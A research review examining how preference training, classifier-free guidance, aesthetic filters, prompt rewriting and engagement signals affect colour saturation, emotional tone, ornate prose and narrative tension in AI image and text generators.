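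### Frightening scenes and smiling faces

This excess of fear does not necessarily contradict the finding by Guo and colleagues that DanceFlux struggles to show negative emotions. Guo and colleagues scored only the faces, whereas Mehta and Buntain classified the mood of the whole picture. A woman smiling in a dark, ruined cathedral could count as happy in the first study and frightening in the second.

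The models also differ in preference training. The first Stable Diffusion had none and DanceFlux had a lot, so generators might start out gloomy and become more cheerful with tuning. GPT-Image-1.5 fits this explanation less well, because it had the highest rates for fear even though OpenAI probably used human preferences somewhere in its training. Running Flux Dev and DanceFlux on the same everyday prompts, and having people rate both the scene and the face, would show whether tuning changes one more than the other.

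### Classifier-free guidance

Guidance can make pictures garish without any help from raters. To prepare a model for it, developers remove the caption from some of the training pictures (10% for the later Stable Diffusion 1 models), so the network learns to work with or without a prompt. When generating, the network makes two predictions of the finished picture at each step, one with the prompt and one without. The generator then combines them:

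$$D_{\text{guided}} = D_{\text{no prompt}} + w\,(D_{\text{prompt}} - D_{\text{no prompt}})$$

At $w = 1$ the guided value equals the prediction with the prompt. At higher values of $w$ the generator goes past that prediction in the direction the prompt shifted it. Suppose a pixel's redness can range from −1 to 1, and the network predicts 0.3 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "sunset". At $w = 7.5$ the guided value is 0.3 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.8, which is redder than any pixel can be. Later steps may correct some of this, but each also applies guidance.

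Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, split the difference between the two predictions into two parts. One is parallel to the prediction with the prompt, and the other is at right angles to it. Adding the parallel part is like turning up the contrast on a television, because it multiplies the whole prediction by

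$$1 + (w-1)\,\frac{\lVert \Delta_{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert D_{\text{prompt}} \rVert}$$

where $\Delta_{\parallel}$ is the parallel part and the bars stand for size. If the parallel part is 5% as large as the prediction, guidance at $w = 15$ multiplies the prediction by 1.7. The part at right angles brings most of the improvement in quality.

Sadat and colleagues therefore shrank the parallel part and made some smaller changes to how guidance works. Average saturation, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.36 to 0.27 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 0.46 to 0.33 for EDM2-S, with little or no loss in the quality of individual pictures. EDM2-S was trained on ImageNet, a research collection of labelled photographs, and takes a category such as a dog breed instead of a written prompt. It is the more informative case because nobody had tuned it on human preferences, so the extra saturation can't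 have come from them.

Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, instead attribute oversaturation to a build-up of redundant low-frequency information, meaning the broad areas of colour and light rather than fine detail. Their method uses changes in this information from one step to the next to find where it is redundant, and gives it less weight there. They report less oversaturation in five models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5.

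Human preferences can still influence how much guidance a developer uses. In *Guidance Matters* (2026), the HPSv2 score for SDXL pictures of an astronaut riding a horse rose from 31.5 to 32.6 as guidance rose from 5.5 to 20, although the picture had started to deteriorate. Over a larger set of prompts, HPSv2 and ImageReward also gave higher scores at higher guidance, while PickScore and LAION's aesthetic predictor didn't. A developer who chose the guidance setting by HPSv2 score alone could get oversaturated pictures without training anything.

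Stronger guidance also makes pictures match their prompts better, and *Guidance Matters* attributes the higher scores to both effects, so this doesn't prove that HPSv2 rewards saturation for its own sake. PickScore's exception fits the muted colours it produced in the inpainting experiments. None of this work measured emotion, so it is still unclear whether strong guidance exaggerates emotion too.

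### Aesthetic filters

Aesthetic filters act even earlier, on the base model's training data. The best-known is LAION's predictor, which uses CLIP's numerical summary of a picture to estimate how people would rate it from 1 to 10. Stable Diffusion 1 came in four versions, and all but the first trained on pictures with estimated scores of about 5 or more.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings used to train this predictor. About 60% of the training pictures came from a website for photography contests, where they averaged 210 ratings each. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by AI enthusiasts, 50 of whom supplied 87% of the ratings. Just 18 people rated the rest. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, chose the predictor's design and the mix of data largely by looking at the results and trusting his own taste.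 This confirms that the predictor was a doubtful control in the face study by Mannering and colleagues.

Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 81,444 works of art, mostly modern paintings. Landscapes, cityscapes and portraits made up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works that scored at least 6.5. Of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, 208 reached that score, compared with only one of Picasso's 762. Bold colour doesn't seem to be enough for a high score, since the median was 5.05 for pop art and 5.87 for realism. These preferences are more for polished pictures than for eye-catching ones, so the filter explains handsome pictures better than garish ones.

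The filter may also affect valence. Each photography contest had a theme, and people voted on how well a photograph suited it. Earlier researchers found that photographs entered under negative themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor learned only the average scores, without the themes, so it may rate pictures lower for having frightening subjects. Taylor and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it. If it's true, the filter removed some frightening pictures from Stable Diffusion's training data, which makes it harder to attribute the excess of fear to that data, as Mehta and Buntain do.

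The four versions of Stable Diffusion 1 offer a rough way to study the aesthetic filter. Version 1.1 trained without it, and version 1.2 continued from there on filtered pictures. Version 1.2 also had 515,000 more training steps and fewer pictures with watermarks, so a proper test would give a second copy of version 1.1 the same extra training without the filter.

### Tuning on a few beautiful pictures

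Developers can also fine-tune a model on a small set of pictures they admire. In *Emu*, Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) started with billions of pictures. Automatic filters, including ones based on aesthetics and number of likes, cut these to 200,000. Annotators picked 20,000 of them, and photography specialists chose the final 2,000. The specialists had guidelines to

choose pictures with vibrant colours, strong contrast and light from an angle, and to avoid monochrome ones.

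After fine-tuning on these pictures, the model beat its earlier version on visual appeal in 82.9% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 91.2% on another set based on real users' requests. These results don't show that people liked the vivid colours in particular, because the chosen pictures also had better composition and focus. Dai and colleagues had decided in advance that good pictures were vivid, and they also adjusted the training noise to make high contrast easier to produce.

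Krea used the same kind of fine-tuning and got less saturation. High saturation and texture problems were common in earlier checkpoints of Krea 2, and the company found that fine-tuning on a small, hand-picked set of attractive pictures particularly helped to fix them. Krea did this before preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, so neither can have caused the early saturation.

A strict aesthetic filter is also an unlikely cause, because Krea used aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor pictures from the pretraining data. Krea also kept AI-generated pictures out of that data, so the model probably didn't copy the look from other generators. Guidance might be responsible if Krea used it when inspecting the checkpoints, but the company doesn't give a cause or any colour measurements. Fine-tuning on beautiful pictures seems to affect colour differently depending on whose idea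 of beauty they reflect and how the model's pictures looked before.

### Rewritten prompts and default styles

The prompt that reaches an image model may not be the one the user typed. OpenAI had GPT-4 rewrite every prompt for DALL·E 3, and developers couldn't turn this off. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-4 expanded a one-line request for an infinite, uniform grid of cubes into four sentences, including instructions for careful painting, an isometric perspective and consistent reflections. If a rewriter adds a glowing sky to a request for a man on a bench, the image will look dramatic because the model followed the rewritten prompt. Developers can check for this in the revised prompt field listed on OpenAI's *Images* reference page.

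Preference signals can also change the prompt rewriter and leave the image model alone. In *POET*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write several versions of each prompt. An unchanged image model drew them all, and an AI judge compared the pictures. The prompts that produced the best and worst pictures became the preferred and rejected examples for DPO. One rewriter's reward included aesthetics, such as composition and richness of detail. GPT-4o preferred the look of its pictures to those from the original prompts 82% of the time. Anyone who saw only the pictures could easily think the image model had changed. Krea warns that rewriters trained this way can settle on a single, safe style.

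Product defaults can also make images look dramatic. According to OpenAI's guide, ChatGPT used the dramatic "vivid" setting for all DALL·E 3 images, so users got it whether or not they would have chosen it. The guide describes the alternative, "natural", as closer to the blander realism of DALL·E 2. OpenAI recommends "natural" for simple or subdued subjects and says "vivid" might be too striking for some purposes. The choice between the two settings is available only for DALL·E 3, not for the later GPT image models. OpenAI doesn't explain how the setting worked, so it's unclear whether "vivid" reflected separate training or just a few extra words in the prompt.

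### Comparisons that isolate preference training

A clean before-and-after test therefore has to keep the guidance, style setting, starting noise and any prompt rewriting the same. Most available comparisons do not keep all of these constant.

| Comparison | What differs | Does it isolate preference training? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after tuning on PickScore | The tuning | Yes, if the guidance was the same |
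| Janus-Pro tuned on HPSv2 or on an object detector | The reward | Yes, it separates the preference reward from reinforcement learning in general |
| Flux Dev and DanceFlux | Further tuning | Partly, because Flux Dev had probably had some already |
| Krea 2 Raw and the finished Krea 2 | Several training stages | No |
| Emu before and after fine-tuning | Training on chosen pictures | No, it shows the effect of that selection |
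| DALL-E 2 and Midjourney v6 | Data, design and training | No |
| Mehta and Buntain's prompts and pictures | One is text and the other an image | No, there is no untuned copy of the same model |
| DALL·E 3 on "vivid" and on "natural" | A product setting | No |

Using the same guidance for the tuned and untuned copies may be slightly unfair, even in the best comparisons. Krea ran its reinforcement learning without guidance and found that the model's unguided pictures soon came much closer to its guided ones. Tuning can apparently build some of the effect of guidance into the model, so the usual amount may then be too much. Researchers could check this by comparing the two copies at several settings, including $w = 1$. If the tuned copy is more saturated only at high settings, its developer could fix the problem by lowering the guidance.

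A clean comparison also measures only what preference training adds. Both copies of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium carry the effects of their original training data and of any aesthetic filter applied to it. If contest voters' taste had already made both copies glossy, the comparison wouldn't show it.

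## Text models: positive tone, ornate prose and missing tension

Researchers can make some cleaner comparisons with text models than with image models, because a few developers publish the base version, the finished version and the stages in between. These comparisons can help explain why some readers find AI prose overwrought, with silences that hum and grief that blooms, while others find it bland, with nice characters whose problems soon go away.

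Besides valence and emotional intensity, these readers may have in mind ornament (decorative wording such as adjectives and similes) or narrative tension (the reader's uncertainty about how things will turn out). Ornament can add salience or polish without adding emotion, and a quiet story can be very tense.

### Two early cases

A few thousand human choices can change the emotional tone of a model's prose. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) took GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and trained it further on books. They showed workers short book excerpts, each with four possible continuations about a sentence long, and asked them to choose the best one, favoring "positive and happy" continuations in one task and "vividly descriptive" ones in another. They then used RLHF to tune the model on each set of choices.

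When the model was tuned on 5,000 choices, people preferred its continuations to the original's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. The happy model ended up 10 nats from its starting point, by the distance measure in the RLHF objective, so a typical sentence from it was about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as likely as before tuning. The descriptive model ended up 6 nats away, a factor of about 400.

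In one test excerpt, three people go to a police station because some men are terrifying the villagers. In the original model's continuation, they ask for an officer. After tuning for happiness, the constable smiled in all three sample continuations, and in one his eyes twinkled as he listened to their tales. His cheerfulness makes the scene much less menacing, although nobody had asked the workers to reward less tension. The descriptive model's samples include a woman crouching tensely in the moonlight and another drawing a sword, so vivid description may have increased the tension, but a few samples aren't enough to establish that. The results also don't show that people like happy or vivid prose, because the workers were instructed to choose it.

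The 2022 Conjecture post *mysteries of mode collapse* gives a fuller version of the wedding-party story that Lee called apocryphal, and attributes it to Paul Christiano, one of Ziegler's co-authors. While Christiano was at OpenAI, researchers accidentally over-optimised a model on a reward for positive sentiment, and it then ended every piece of fiction they gave it with a wedding party. The plot usually led there plausibly, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. Presumably the reward model gave weddings its highest scores. This is a second-hand anecdote without published data, and it concerns a model that OpenAI had tuned only for positivity.

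People can easily blame the wrong training method for a model's behavior. The same post originally attributed the repetitive answers of another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, to RLHF. The author later learned that OpenAI had trained that model by a different method, though apparently with the same human feedback.

### Votes for cheerful answers

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, tested whether visitors who vote on LMArena favour happy answers without being told to. The study used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the tone of the chatbots' replies into five classes, from very negative to very positive.

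Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive answers did so 59% of the time. Very negative answers, which include angry and sarcastic ones, also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, but mildly negative answers did so only 36% of the time.

Answers with stronger emotion usually beat milder ones, whether the emotion was positive or negative. Very positive answers beat positive ones 55% of the time, and very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, as the intensity view predicts. But very positive answers also beat very negative ones 57% of the time, as the pleasantness view predicts, so the voters seem to have liked both strong emotion and a positive tone.

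These win rates don't isolate the effect of tone. Chen and colleagues suggest that very negative answers did well because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Voters may also have preferred some answers because they were correct. In LMArena's sample of a negative reply, the chatbot scolds the user for including an unnecessary detail, then gets a simple riddle wrong by saying a girl has seven sisters instead of one. In its sample of a very negative reply, the chatbot correctly says that nobody has ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge.

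To separate tone from quality, Chen and colleagues used a regression that is, in outline, the Bradley–Terry formula with extra terms for style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k c_k\,(x_{A,k} - x_{B,k})\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $s$ is the general strength of the model that produced each answer, $x_k$ is a stylistic feature such as length or tone, and $c_k$ is how much that feature helps.

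| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Emojis | −0.004 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |

Length seems to matter much more than tone, though the comparison is rough because the features differ in scale. Emojis had almost no effect of their own, which gives little support to Surge AI's complaint that they win votes. Tone and formatting still mattered enough to change the leaderboard. After the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the drier Claude 3.7 rose.

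Chen and colleagues concede that cheerful answers might also be better in ways that the regression doesn't capture. People chose the flattering answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study only about half the time, so voters may like a friendly answer without liking praise for themselves. The votes were on chatbot replies, and people may have different preferences for stories.

### More ornament after tuning

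The best-known comparison of prose from base and tuned models is *Do LLMs write like humans?* by Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024). They collected 12,000 texts by people, including news, academic prose, fiction and film scripts. They gave each model roughly the first 500 words of a text, had it write 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with the author's next 500 words. The models included base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.

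The tuned models had a dense, noun-heavy style. They used nominalisations (nouns like "development" that come from verbs or adjectives) 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did, and present participial clauses, as in "leaning on his agility, he dances around the ring", 2 to 5 times as often. The base Llama 3 models were closer to the human rates.

Vocabulary also changed. The larger tuned Llama 3 used "unease" 63 times as often as the human authors, "palpable" 47 times as often and "pang" 25 times as often. The ten words that its base version overused most included "bananas" and "paperback", but none of these three. OpenAI's GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" in 23% of its texts, but its base version isn't public, so its tuning may not be the cause.

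Such large multiples don't make the average sentence emotional. If people use a word twice in a million words, a model that uses it 60 times as often still uses it only about once in 8,300 words. Readers may notice it anyway, particularly in a news report, where people rarely use words like "palpable".

Reinhart and colleagues' comparison covers all of Meta's tuning, which included training on example answers as well as on preferences. They couldn't tell which part changed the style because the companies don't publish enough detail. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that a base version of Llama came closest to human style, and that the effect of tuning on GPT-3.5 varied by genre.

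AI models also add ornament when they edit. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) had three models revise people's essays. The revisions contained 57% to 90% more adjectives and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns than the original drafts. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives. The loss of pronouns makes the prose less personal, which could help explain why it seems both overdecorated and cold. But the study compares AI revisions with human drafts, so it doesn't show whether tuning caused either change.

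Tuning doesn't increase every eye-catching habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) counted em dashes, which writers often use for emphasis. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per thousand words and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, while eight essays by people averaged 3.2. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.5, and the tuned version used none. Freeburg thinks raters at some companies rewarded a habit that the model had already picked up from web formatting, while Meta's tuning removed it. That is plausible, but only the Llama figures compare a model with its own base version, and they come from a small test.

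### Less conflict in stories

Ornate wording doesn't necessarily mean more emotion. The most detailed comparison of stories before and after tuning found less emotion after tuning. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of OLMo 32B, an open language model: the base version, one after fine-tuning on example answers, one after DPO, and one after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They cut off human-written stories at four points between 40% and 90% of the way through and had each version write five continuations. An automatic classifier labeled the main emotion in each sentence.

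The main collection was 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*. The table shows the approximate share of sentences in each class.

| | Conflict | Surprise or curiosity | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| Base model | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| After all tuning | 7.5% | 13% | 45% |

The base model was far more dramatic than the magazine's authors, perhaps because the web has so much highly emotional writing. Fine-tuning made it much calmer than they were and mainly removed conflict and surprise. Sentences about loss or affection stayed fairly common, so fine-tuning didn't remove all emotion or replace sadness with joy.

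Li and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that tuning left the model further from the human level than the base model had been. The base model had about 27 percentage points too much conflict, while the tuned one had 12.5 too little. For neutral sentences, both missed by about 16 points. Li and colleagues use the claim to argue against a friendlier interpretation, that tuning cuts excess emotion as a good editor would. Their better argument is that a good editor wouldn't have cut the emotional charge to half that of *The New Yorker*.

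Tuning left other models closer to the human level. In Qwen2.5-32B, the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 68% to 39%, close to the magazine's 41%. It fell from 68% to 35% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 55% to 33% in Gemma 3 12B.

The gap between human and model writing also depended on where the human writing came from. Stories from StoryStar, a free website where anyone can publish, had an emotional share of only 23%, about 6 points above the tuned OLMo's continuations of them. For *The New Yorker*, the gap was 21 points. Across three collections of fiction, the human averages varied by 17.8 points and the tuned model's by only 3.3, so OLMo's emotional level stayed much the same whatever it was continuing.

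Tuning also made the stories' pace more even. Li and colleagues measured how much the meaning shifts from each sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of these shifts by their average. This ratio is high when a writer lingers on one thing and then leaps to another. It was 0.105 for *The New Yorker*'s authors, 0.096 for the base model, 0.089 after fine-tuning and 0.081 after DPO. The tuned model's stories weren't slower than the human ones, since their average shift was slightly larger.

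Of the three tuning stages, only DPO counts as preference training. It reduced the stylistic variation between stories from 84% of the human level to 49%, and the last stage barely changed that figure. The effect of the earlier fine-tuning is harder to judge, because the base model received only the story, while the tuned versions also received an instruction to continue it.

Part of the emotional change may therefore come from the instruction. The classifier is also limited because it counts how many sentences contain an emotion, not how strong the emotion is. It agreed reasonably well with people (κ = 0.68), and Li and colleagues say it tends to miss strong emotion equally in human and AI text.

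### Plots that settle early

Researchers have tested plots less carefully than sentences. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used Wikipedia synopses of 819 little-known films. The team gave GPT-4, now an old model, each film's genre, opening situation and altered title, and asked it to write its own synopsis. Annotators trained in English or story analysis then judged 440 of the synopses.

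GPT-4 wrote fewer unhappy endings than people did. The hero's fortunes fell steadily in 14.6% of the human plots and 1.3% of GPT-4's. They fell, rose and fell again in 9.3% of the human plots and 1.7% of GPT-4's. They rose steadily in 4.4% of the human plots and 13.0% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 also introduced the major setback and the climax too early, leaving a long stretch in which little was at stake.

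Tian and colleagues measured valence and emotional intensity separately. For each sentence, they had GPT-4 choose three adjectives for the main character's feelings, then looked up how positive and how intense people had rated those adjectives. The human plots were more intense and less positive than the generated ones, and both gaps widened after the midpoint. Tian and colleagues suggest RLHF as one possible explanation for the happy endings, but they had no base version of GPT-4 to compare.

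Newer models still seem to have trouble with tension. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures tension by how hard a story's ending is to predict. After each sentence, a language model writes 100 possible endings and another model checks how many match the real one. If 85 don't match, the score at that point is 0.85. The paper compares human stories with stories by the ten highest-scoring models on a creative-writing leaderboard.

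| | Average score | Score in the last fifth of the story | Share of a peak that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.77 | 0.61 | 52% |
| StoryStar | 0.66 | 0.38 | 35% |
| Ten leading AI models | 0.63 | 0.22 | 23% |

The models' average is only slightly below that of StoryStar's amateurs, but they do much worse near the end, when nearly four-fifths of the predicted endings are already right. The last column shows how much of a sudden rise in uncertainty remains over the next ten measured points. Questions raised in the AI stories were usually answered soon afterward.

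An unpredictable story isn't necessarily tense, since nonsense is unpredictable too. Sui and colleagues had five expert readers rate the tension in six AI stories, and the ratings matched the scores fairly well (rank correlation 0.66), though six stories is a small sample. The same models wrote less predictable stories when told to first plan in detail what to withhold from the reader. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the score near the end from 0.14 to 0.34. The models could therefore produce more tension than they did by default.

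### Melodramatic and bland at once

The following passage is an invented illustration. The plain version is:

> Ruth found her husband's suitcase in the hall. He was going to his mother's for the weekend. She put the kettle on.

The heightened version has the same events in the same order:

> Ruth found her husband's suitcase standing in the hall like a tombstone, and a pang of unease unfurled in her chest. He was going to his mother's for the weekend. Relief washed over her, warm and golden, and she put the kettle on.

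The heightened version has far more ornament and stronger emotion but hardly any more tension, because the second sentence still explains the suitcase. Readers might call it melodramatic for its wording or bland for its lack of plot. Deleting the explanation from the plain version adds much more tension, because Ruth's husband may then be leaving her, and she may know it: "Ruth found her husband's suitcase in the hall. She put the kettle on."

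Good fiction can work in this quiet way. Sui and colleagues tested *New Yorker* stories including John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", in which a married man walks a guest home through the snow and looks at her small room. At 91% of the way through the story, 45% of the predicted endings were still wrong.

The evidence only partly supports the claim that AI fiction has melodramatic sentences and bland plots, and the findings about plots show little about the effects of tuning.

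| Finding | Level | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned Llama 3 overuses "unease" and "palpable" | Words | Tuned models with their own base versions, and with people |
| AI editing adds adjectives | Words | AI with people |
| Tuned OLMo writes fewer sentences of conflict and surprise | Sentences | A tuned model with its own base version, and with people |
| Tuned OLMo moves between topics more evenly | Passage | A tuned model with its own base version, and with people |
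| GPT-4 avoids unhappy endings | Plot | AI with people |
| AI endings are easier to predict | Plot | AI with people |

Tuned models seem to choose more ornate words, but OLMo's sentences became calmer and its passages more even. People who call the writing "melodramatic" may therefore be reacting more to ornate wording and a few conspicuous emotion words than to strong emotion throughout. No study in the table tested this directly by measuring both ornament and tension in the same stories.

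No one measured how predictable a base model's endings are either. Such a comparison could mislead, because base models often wander off the subject and their endings could be hard to predict just because they make no sense. Researchers could avoid this problem by having people rate both the coherence and the tension of OLMo's stories at each stage of tuning.

### Expert and general readers

Raters' taste in prose depends partly on their training. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and graduates of leading creative-writing programmes write passages of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Twenty-eight judges with the same training as the human writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages in pairs, one human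 and one AI, without knowing which was which.

The expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. When judging quality, they chose the AI passage in about 27% of comparisons, while the general readers chose it in about 57% (both figures are calculated from the published odds ratios). The experts agreed with each other moderately well (κ = 0.41), while the general readers hardly agreed at all (κ = 0.08). The experts had also written the study's human passages. None judged their own, but they may have favoured the kind of writing they had learned to produce.

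In the idealised formula for a fully tuned model with β = 0.1, the general readers' slight preference for AI-style prose would multiply its odds by about 20. A model that began by writing that way a fifth of the time would end up doing so 83% of the time. With the experts' choices, such prose would almost disappear. Because agreement among the general readers was low, many of them would get prose they hadn't chosen, which makes the first result look worse.

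But the general readers may have preferred the AI passages for reasons other than their clichés. Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, which removed many of its stylistic habits. An AI detector identified 97% of the passages from ordinary prompting as AI-written, but only 3% of those from the retrained models. When the passages came from the retrained models, the experts chose the AI passage for quality 58% of the time and the general readers 70%.

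The retrained models did better with general readers despite using fewer clichés. This counts against the idea that untrained raters favour flashy phrases for their own sake, though the retraining changed much more than clichés. A reader might also ignore a flashy phrase when carefully comparing two literary passages but still be swayed by it when skimming.

### Typicality bias

Raters' liking for familiar text could produce clichés even if they don't particularly want them. Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind MPS, call this liking typicality bias. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found that annotators tend to choose answers to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct.

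The formula for an ideally tuned model shows how this could narrow its writing. Suppose that familiarity adds $\alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to the reward of each output $y$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its probability in the starting model and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The tuned model's probabilities are then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

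where $r(y)$ is the rest of the reward. Imagine a story with only three possible last lines, all equally good. In the starting model, the couple make up 60% of the time, never speak again 30% of the time, and discover that they are cousins 10% of the time. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. If α is twice β, they become 89%, 11% and 0.4%. Raters needn't dislike the cousins for them to disappear.

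This is a better explanation for the sameness of tuned models' writing than for its calm. OLMo's base model wrote more sentences of conflict than of any other class in the table, so a bias towards its most common kind of sentence should have increased conflict, but tuning reduced it. The bias could still favour calm if individual neutral sentences are more predictable than individual sentences of conflict, because conflict can be written in more ways. Li and colleagues' figures don't show whether they are.

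Familiarity may also affect AI judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it, and that they prefer typical AI style in creative writing. It also finds that tuning makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes its preferences as a judge. This makes it hard to attribute an AI judge's preference for familiar prose to its own tuning.

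Sui and colleagues used a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4 scores stories on 22 criteria. GPT-5.2 scored 83.8 and the *New Yorker* stories scored 78.6, but none of the criteria measures tension directly. Sui and colleagues say that even when a scoring guide does include tension, AI judges tend to give higher scores for urgent language and explicit names for emotions. Tuning a model on such scores could make its prose more heightened without making its plots less predictable.

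Some clichés come from the stories in the tuning data. AI models often write about a man called Elias in a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced this habit in one open model to 3,053 stories in the data used after its base training, and Li and colleagues describe the source as preference data. Raters can only choose between the stories they are shown, so if both stories contain a cliché, the preferred one will contain it too.

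## Training on likes, clicks and continued use

If engagement signals favour stronger emotion than ratings do, training on engagement should make a model more emotionally intense. The most direct test of that premise comes from social media, where researchers have compared a feed ranked by engagement with what the same users said they wanted.

### Ranking on Twitter

Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting how each user would engage with them. In April 2023 it predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied this ranking with 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the ranking selected and the ten latest tweets from accounts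 the user followed. The users judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy each tweet's writer seemed, and how much of each emotion they themselves felt. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the latest ones (by 0.47 standard deviations), more anxiety (0.23) and more sadness (0.22). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random ranked tweet would be angrier than a random latest one about 63% of the time. The ranked tweets also made users feel more anger (0.27), anxiety (0.12), sadness (0.09) and happiness (0.12). So ranking by engagement made the feed more emotional, mostly in negative ways but also in positive ones. This surprised Milli and colleagues. They had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test whether a ranking brings users back.

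Users wanted tweets like the ranked ones only slightly more than tweets like the latest ones (0.06). Among political tweets, where the gap in expressed anger reached 0.75, they wanted the ranked ones less (−0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when they had the ranked feed.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. Compared with the engagement feed, it contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, both in the tweets and in the readers. This is what we would expect if ranking by engagement promotes intensity and ranking by stated preference promotes pleasantness. The test was exploratory, though. It also drew on only about twenty tweets per user, about half of them already selected for engagement, so it can't show what a whole site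 ranked by stated preference would look like.

The third feed was less partisan mainly because users had removed tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards users' own side but about as much towards the other side, so people's stated preferences aren't always the more high-minded ones.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the basic human values expressed in posts in the feeds of 715 American X users with the values those users held, and traced the mismatch to tensions within engagement. The study concerns values, not emotions, but it suggests that the gap between users' behaviour and their stated wishes persists.

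### Ranking posts and generating them

A generator trained on engagement might not produce output as angry as Twitter's feed, because much of the feed's anger may have come from the subjects of its posts. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about political opponents were far more likely to be shared, and that this effect was much stronger than that of emotional language. A ranking algorithm can choose the subject, for example by showing an attack on the other party instead of a photograph of food. When a user asks a generator for a picture of a teapot, the user has already chosen the subject, so the generator can change only the style and mood.

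Engagement can also mean different things in different products. People often reply to a tweet because they disagree with it. Somebody who downloads or edits a generated picture presumably has some use for it, so engagement with a generator may be closer to a stated preference than engagement with a feed.

A ranking algorithm can only choose among posts that people have written, so the feed can't become angrier than the angriest posts available. A generator isn't limited in this way because it can produce something new for every request, and preference training can make emotional outputs a large share of what it produces even if they have only a slight advantage over other outputs. The Twitter results therefore show that engagement and stated wishes can favour different emotions, but they can't show how emotionally intense a generator's outputs would become.

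### Likes on companies' pictures

*Measuring and Improving Engagement of Text-to-Image Generation Models* (2025) is the most direct work on pictures. Khurana, Singla and colleagues collected 168 million tweets that 10,135 company accounts posted between 2007 and January 2023. For each account, they put the 10% of tweets with the most likes in a high group, the next 30% in a medium group and the rest in a low group, leaving out tweets with very few likes. They sorted within each account because a famous brand's dullest picture may get more likes than a small firm's best. Filtering left about 840,000 examples. Tweets in the high group averaged 2,435 likes and those in the low group 132.

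They then tested whether existing scoring models could predict how many likes a picture got relative to others from the same account. For comparison, they trained their own model, EngageNet, to predict likes from the picture, the company, the date and a description.

| Scoring model | Correlation with likes |
|---|---|
| HPS (the predecessor of HPSv2) | 0.07 |
| PickScore | 0.07 |
| LAION's aesthetic predictor | 0.07 |
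| CLIP | 0.04 |
| ImageReward | 0.03 |
| EngageNet, trained on random numbers instead of likes | 0.06 |
| EngageNet, without the company and date | 0.45 |
| EngageNet | 0.62 |

The existing models did about as well as a copy of EngageNet trained on random numbers. Khurana and colleagues conclude that models of what people find attractive fail to measure what viewers engage with.

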